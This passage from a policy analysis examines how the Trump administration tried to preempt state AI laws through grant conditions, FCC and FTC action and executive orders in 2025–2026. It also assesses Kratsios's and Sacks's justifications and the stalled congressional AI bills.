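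States fighting a BEAD condition could reuse much of that case. Congress set a formula for dividing the money, and nothing in the statute appears to let NTIA withhold it over unrelated policies. Trump tried to connect the two by telling Commerce to explain how varied state AI laws threaten broadband projects, but a transparency rule for AI developers seems unlikely to interfere with building networks. The Spending Clause argument also looks plausible. The Supreme Court requires conditions on federal money to be clear to states when they accept it and related to the program's purpose. NTIA had announced each state's BEAD allocation in June 2023, more than two years before the AI condition existed.

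Congress's record would also help the states. The moratorium that senators struck in July 2025 set a milder condition on BEAD money than Trump's. Under its final drafts, a state would have risked its BEAD funds only if it accepted a share of $500 million in new money. Trump's condition could apply to any state with a law on Commerce's list.

However, the BEAD statute gives the government two defenses it lacked in the Rhode Island case. Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from the APA, which probably removes one of the three grounds. It also told courts hearing challenges under the statute to overturn those decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to argue that this limit does not cover claims that NTIA had no power to act at all. Courts sometimes accept such arguments, but the exception is narrow. The states' case therefore looks respectable but harder to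 win than the one over transport grants. The Rhode Island ruling also does not bind other courts, because it came from a district court.

Other grants are even harder to assess. The federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year, and agencies have some discretion over more than a quarter of it. Some statutes may let an agency refuse a grant for almost any reason, while others leave it little choice.

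The threat could work even without a court victory, because a state might lose the use of its money for years while it sued. During the moratorium fight, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry had pointed out that this pressure falls hardest on small conservative states with large rural populations, which need BEAD funds, while California and New York can afford to give them up and keep enforcing their technology laws.

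So far NTIA has not carried out the threat. In March 2026 it postponed the rules on which states would lose money, saying it needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September it let states use part of the $21 billion for another round of construction, and one outside estimate in StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds* put the amount at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. Money spent on construction is no longer non-deployment money, so the new round could shrink the funds Trump wanted to use as leverage.

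The delay has affected states regardless of their AI laws. On September 30, a group of senators including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy pressed NTIA to release the overdue rules (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). A large state might respond as California did in a similar dispute over net neutrality. California accepted $1.4 billion in BEAD money but said it would stand by its net neutrality laws, which the program's terms forbid (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*).

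### Asking regulators to preempt

A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given it power over the subject. The FCC's main statute, the Communications Act, covers telecommunications, and the FCC has never claimed significant authority over AI development. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said in 2025 that the agency was "taking a look" at whether it had such authority. Courts have also become less receptive to such claims. The Supreme Court no longer defers to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and it requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption, called the attempt to use the Communications Act this way "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Trump asked the FCC only to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a standard, so the agency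 could comply with the order and still conclude that it has no power to preempt state AI laws.

The FTC at least has a statute that plainly applies to AI companies, since Congress has banned unfair or deceptive practices across most of the economy. In July 2026 the FTC proposed the policy statement that Trump had requested and took comments until the end of the month, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). According to PPC Land, a marketing trade site, the reasoning is that if a state penalizes a developer when its model's results differ between racial groups, the developer might quietly distort accurate answers to avoid liability while still advertising the model as accurate. Under this reasoning, the FTC Act would preempt the state's rule because the distortion would deceive customers and a state cannot require a company to break federal law.

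The argument's weakness is that it assumes the developer makes the adjustment quietly. A developer that told customers about it could obey both laws, leaving no conflict for federal law to resolve. Colorado's original law was also a poor example, as Bullock had argued before the FTC acted, because it banned only discrimination that was already unlawful and none of its requirements appeared to call for a false answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place and that judging the accuracy of AI output would violate the First Amendment (EFF, 2026). A policy statement generally cannot preempt state laws by itself, but companies could cite it when they challenge those laws.

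### What the states did

Colorado's legislature gave the administration the result it wanted by repealing SB 24-205 and replacing it with a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The lawsuit added pressure, but the original law already faced opposition within the state. Governor Jared Polis, the Democrat who had signed it, disliked it so much that he supported federal preemption to get rid of it.

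Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators elsewhere introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans wrote some of them. Many of the new bills are narrower than earlier ones and cover topics such as how chatbots interact with children or how employers use AI. Trump's order may have encouraged that caution, and a count of bills leaves out any that legislators decided not to write. But before he signed it, governors were already vetoing or derailing broader bills because they feared burdening the industry.

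Illinois legislators went further than California and New York had, passing a bill that requires developers of large advanced models to have plans for preventing catastrophes, such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack, and to hire an independent auditor to check that they follow their own policies. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the president's threat, saying, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The bill had nearly unanimous support, including from Republicans.

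## How did Kratsios and Sacks explain acting by order, and do their reasons hold?

Kratsios mostly defended the AI Action Plan and the July orders, in which Trump directed agencies to use powers they already had. Sacks mostly defended the December order, which targeted state laws that Trump had no power to cancel. Kratsios's reasons hold up better, partly because he acknowledged how little the executive branch could do alone.

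### Kratsios: start now, with the powers available

Kratsios gave his fullest explanation on July 30, 2025, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (CSIS, 2025), he recalls a debate during the presidential transition over whether to answer Biden's order with another national AI strategy. Trump's team decided against it. He said of the plan's actions, "We want people to begin doing these as soon as possible."

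Dean Ball, who helped write the plan, made the same point in more legal terms on the day it came out. In Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, he described the plan as a catalogue of steps that agencies could take over the next one to three years with "existing funding and statutory authorities". The plan's modest legal reach was therefore deliberate. It left out tools that would first have required action by Congress, so agencies could start at once.

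Starting quickly is a good reason to use an order, but it doesn't guarantee results. Kratsios told CSIS that he would judge the data-center policy by the time from a first application to "shovels in the ground". In written testimony to a House subcommittee on January 14, 2026, he called the effort to cut red tape "enormously successful" (Kratsios, 2026). That was premature by his own measure, because in August the Wilson Center still could not show that permits were arriving any faster.

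Kratsios also thought that most AI regulation needed no new AI law. He criticized the European Union for writing a single set of rules for AI. He would rather have the Food and Drug Administration regulate AI in medical diagnosis and the Transportation Department regulate self-driving cars. Statutes already give those agencies authority, so a president can direct their work by order. This approach is reasonable for AI products with an obvious regulator. It works less well for a general-purpose model that could help someone write software or design a pathogen. For such dangers, Kratsios looked to government testers, including CAISI, which has no statute of its own.

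John Hamre, the president of CSIS, added when he introduced Kratsios that only the president's office can produce a single AI policy, because federal departments work separately and AI cuts across all of them. Gregory Allen, who conducted the interview, gave the example of bringing intelligence agencies into export control enforcement, which no single department could have arranged. Such coordination is probably the best use of an executive order, because it concerns only how the government runs itself.

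### What Kratsios left to Congress

Allen recalled an earlier speech in which Kratsios said the July orders made the most of the president's existing authority. But Kratsios thought that authority was limited. On July 24, the day after the plan came out, he said that "it's not executive branch action that's going to solve this problem", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Science Chief*. He seems to have meant conflicting state rules, and he said the solution had to be able to pass Congress.

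Kratsios was clearer at CSIS, where Allen asked whether the administration was trying to "max out" its influence over state AI laws, and mentioned federal grants and the FCC. Kratsios called both "pretty niche" and said that "there's not as much as you think you could do alone". He said the "ultimate solution" needed Congress and some agreement between the parties.

Asked about a legislative agenda, Kratsios said the administration had no particular priorities yet, but he named four subjects that involved Congress:

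- preemption, which was "mostly in their court instead of ours";
- copyright, where courts were deciding whether developers may train models on protected works;
- CAISI, to which Congress could give "statutory cover" for its long-term work;
- money for AI research.

Five months later, Trump made the two "niche" tools central to his order against state AI laws. He did not entirely overrule Kratsios, because he also told him and Sacks to draft legislation. Kratsios's July remarks help explain why the order achieved so little directly.

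### Sacks: one national rulebook

On December 8, 2025, Trump and Sacks posted that an order was days away, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Another firm, Goodwin (2025), quotes a post in which Sacks described a model that developers build in one state, train in a second, run in a third and deliver over national networks. He called this "clearly interstate commerce" and wrote that the Constitution's framers had meant the federal government to regulate it. *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House* (Lee, 2025) reports that Sacks also argued state laws would "stymie innovation" and let China "race ahead".

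At the signing on December 11, Sacks said that states were considering more than 1,000 AI bills and had passed over 100. He promised to push back only on the "most onerous and excessive" laws and to leave child safety alone, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025). The next day he told Bloomberg that fifty sets of rules would be hardest on startups and that the administration would work with Congress on a single framework. He called Colorado's law "probably the most excessive" and was unsure whether the government would challenge California or New York, according to Insurance Journal.

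These reasons support having one national standard much more than they support a president pursuing it by order. The interstate commerce argument, for instance, is a reason for Congress to act, since Congress holds the power to regulate that commerce. If Sacks is right about how AI is built and sold, Congress can preempt state AI laws, but few people dispute that it can. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a positive step for similar reasons, saying that many AI debates belong at the federal level, but that doesn't settle which branch should decide them.

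The worry about startups is fair. Kratsios had made the same point at CSIS, saying that a multi-trillion-dollar company has enough lawyers to follow California's and Colorado's laws at once and a small one probably doesn't. But the burden depends on the law. Colorado's original law could apply to small firms, while California's SB 53 covers only advanced models that few startups develop. Sacks's count of bills also overstates the burden, since a bill imposes no requirements until it passes, and by his own figures about nine in ten had not. Above all, the order did not exempt startups from any state law, and it left them guessing which laws would survive.

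Competition with China explains the hurry, and it would strongly support an order that could produce a uniform rule sooner than Congress could. Trump's order could only put pressure on states, so the case for it rests on Sacks's other claim, that the order was a limited measure against a few bad laws until Congress acted. Suing over Colorado's law fitted that description, but supporting xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools fitted it much less well.

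### Was Congress unable to act?

Congress passed at least two relevant laws in 2025. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on May 19, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The House passed the act 409 to 2.

The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on July 18, is a better comparison, though it regulates stablecoins rather than AI. Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Sacks was also Trump's adviser on crypto, and there too Trump had begun with an executive order. He signed it on January 23, the same day as EO 14179, and it set up a working group to propose rules for digital assets. Less than six months later, Congress passed a statute with votes from both parties, 68 to 30 in the Senate and 308 to 122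 in the House. The act even includes a compromise between federal and state power. Issuers with up to $10 billion in stablecoins can choose a state regulator if the state's rules are substantially similar to the federal ones.

Neither law proves that Congress could easily have passed a national AI standard. One dealt with fake nudes, which few people defend. The other regulated stablecoins, and that industry wanted federal rules because they would make its product more respectable. Lawmakers had also worked on stablecoins for years. The moratorium offered states much less, since it would have blocked their AI laws without replacing them with a comparable federal law.

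Sacks could fairly say that Congress had done very little on broad AI legislation. In February 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted. Lack of preparation was not the reason, since a bipartisan House task force had published 89 recommendations in December 2024. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-led the task force, says in *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte* that many of them match the Action Plan.

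Some of the obstruction came from Trump's own party. In late 2024, Ted Cruz and a few other Republican senators kept several AI measures out of must-pass legislation, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). One measure Cruz opposed would have authorized the AI Safety Institute, which the administration later renamed CAISI. It had broad support from both parties and from industry, but Cruz saw it as an extension of Biden's approach. Republicans had therefore helped to block the "statutory cover" that Kratsios requested for CAISI seven months later.

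Congress considered preemption in 2025 and declined to adopt it, even though Republicans controlled both chambers, so "unable" is the wrong word. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said Trump's order doubled down on a policy that Congress had rejected "not once, but twice". "Rejected" is a little strong for the second occasion, because Congress never voted separately on preemption in the defense bill. Still, Congress's choice not to adopt preemption is a weaker excuse for acting alone than deadlock would have been.

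### Did the White House then seek a statute?

The White House did seek legislation, though less energetically than Sacks had suggested. In September 2025, Kratsios told a Senate subcommittee that he was willing to work on legislation, including Cruz's SANDBOX Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies* (2025). The bill would let companies request waivers from federal regulations for two years at a time, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

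In March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework Trump had requested in his December order. Kratsios said it would protect writers, musicians and filmmakers and ensure they were paid when AI companies used their work, according to Axios' *Kratsios says Trump AI push won't raise power bills* (2026). Copyright was another subject he had earlier left to Congress.

Members of Congress wrote their own bills, and several went well beyond the "minimally burdensome" standard that Trump wanted.

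| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Hickenlooper, Cantwell, Young, Blackburn) | Give CAISI a basis in statute | Reintroduced in February 2026; included in the House draft below |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Set transparency and incident-reporting rules for frontier developers, and preempt state laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
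| FRONTIER Act (three Republicans, three Democrats) | Turn the draft's frontier-model provisions into a separate bill | Introduced July 23; in committee in September |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Create a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and preempt state laws | Talks at a standstill on September 29 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI | Lacked the support for a floor vote in mid-September |

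The House draft shows how hard it is to strike a bargain. It came from Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wanted more oversight of AI. LawAI called it a true compromise in that "everyone hates it". LawAI opposed passing the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Jung, who supports a national standard, concluded that preemption would require a deal between the parties even with all three branches of government involved.

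*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that by September the Senate talks looked like the only route to a law before 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the draft. Less than three weeks later, Cruz said that he and Amy Klobuchar, his Democratic counterpart in the talks, still had no agreement and that a committee could not take up the bill until after the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

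In mid-September Trump posted that the only control AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president and that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory power over AI companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. Democrats share the blame for the stalemate in Congress, since some would not accept preemption in exchange for a weak federal standard. But Trump's post is hard to reconcile with the claim that his orders were filling a gap until Congress acted, because he seemed content for Congress not to act.

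The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate, wants mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026). In a November 19 letter to both men, John Hickenlooper complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and suggested a special committee on AI (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2026). Democrats were discussing what to pass next year. Trump can veto their bills, but Sacks's best chance of getting a light national standard was probably in the two years when Republicans controlled Congress.

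### More orders and a voluntary accord

Meanwhile, on June 2, 2026, Trump signed another order, EO 14409, which set up the voluntary federal review of new frontier models. Some people worried that the review would grow into an "FDA for AI", with the government approving models as it approves drugs. Sacks answered that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), an article on the conservative media site NewsBusters. But at the December signing, Trump himself had called for "a central source of approval" for AI developers.

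Trump chose to make the review voluntary, although he could have tried to require it under the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used as the basis for his reporting requirement. A voluntary review avoids a lawsuit, but it leaves the government without a remedy when a company refuses.

Trump took the same approach on September 29, when he and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In an order the same day, he told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", but this did not change its legal definition, according to Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. If they do, the accord will have produced safeguards faster than any bill in Congress, though those safeguards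 would not bind companies that had not signed.

### Durability and public consent

The usual criticism of making policy by executive order is that the next president can undo it, as Trump did to Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Kratsios implicitly accepted this when he asked Congress for a legal basis for CAISI's long-term work.

The ease of changing an executive order can also be useful, and Kratsios unintentionally gave an example. He ridiculed Biden's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, saying that more than 33 models had already passed it. But Biden had set that number in an order and let the Commerce Department replace it, which would have been much quicker than amending a statute. Kratsios also complained that European lawmakers had begun writing their AI Act before language models were what they are today. Both examples support keeping technical details out of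 statutes. But Congress can write the basic duties into law and let an agency update the numbers, so neither example shows that it should leave those duties to a president.

Critics also say that orders bypass public debate. This is less true of the Action Plan than of the December order. The White House asked for comments on the plan and received about 10,000, from AI companies, banks, civil society groups and Hollywood stars, and Ball called them essential. The public got to discuss the December order in advance only because a draft leaked, but that debate improved the order. Members of Congress from both parties objected, the White House delayed the order, and the final version limited what the proposed legislation could preempt, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

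Congress doesn't always work in the open either. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call it a serious mistake that Schumer conducted much of the Senate's AI work in private in 2023. The important difference is that legislators can vote down a bill, whereas even ten thousand people commenting on a president's plan can't stop it. Voters can also hold legislators to account later. Hickok and Rotenberg cite an exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

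Defenders of the December order can reply that it was meant to lead to legislation, and it did produce a proposal within about three months. The June order may prove more useful in preparing for legislation, because officials are learning how to test models before Congress decides whether to require testing. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally, but he told Roll Call that he still wants a statute "so we know that it's going to be done going forward".
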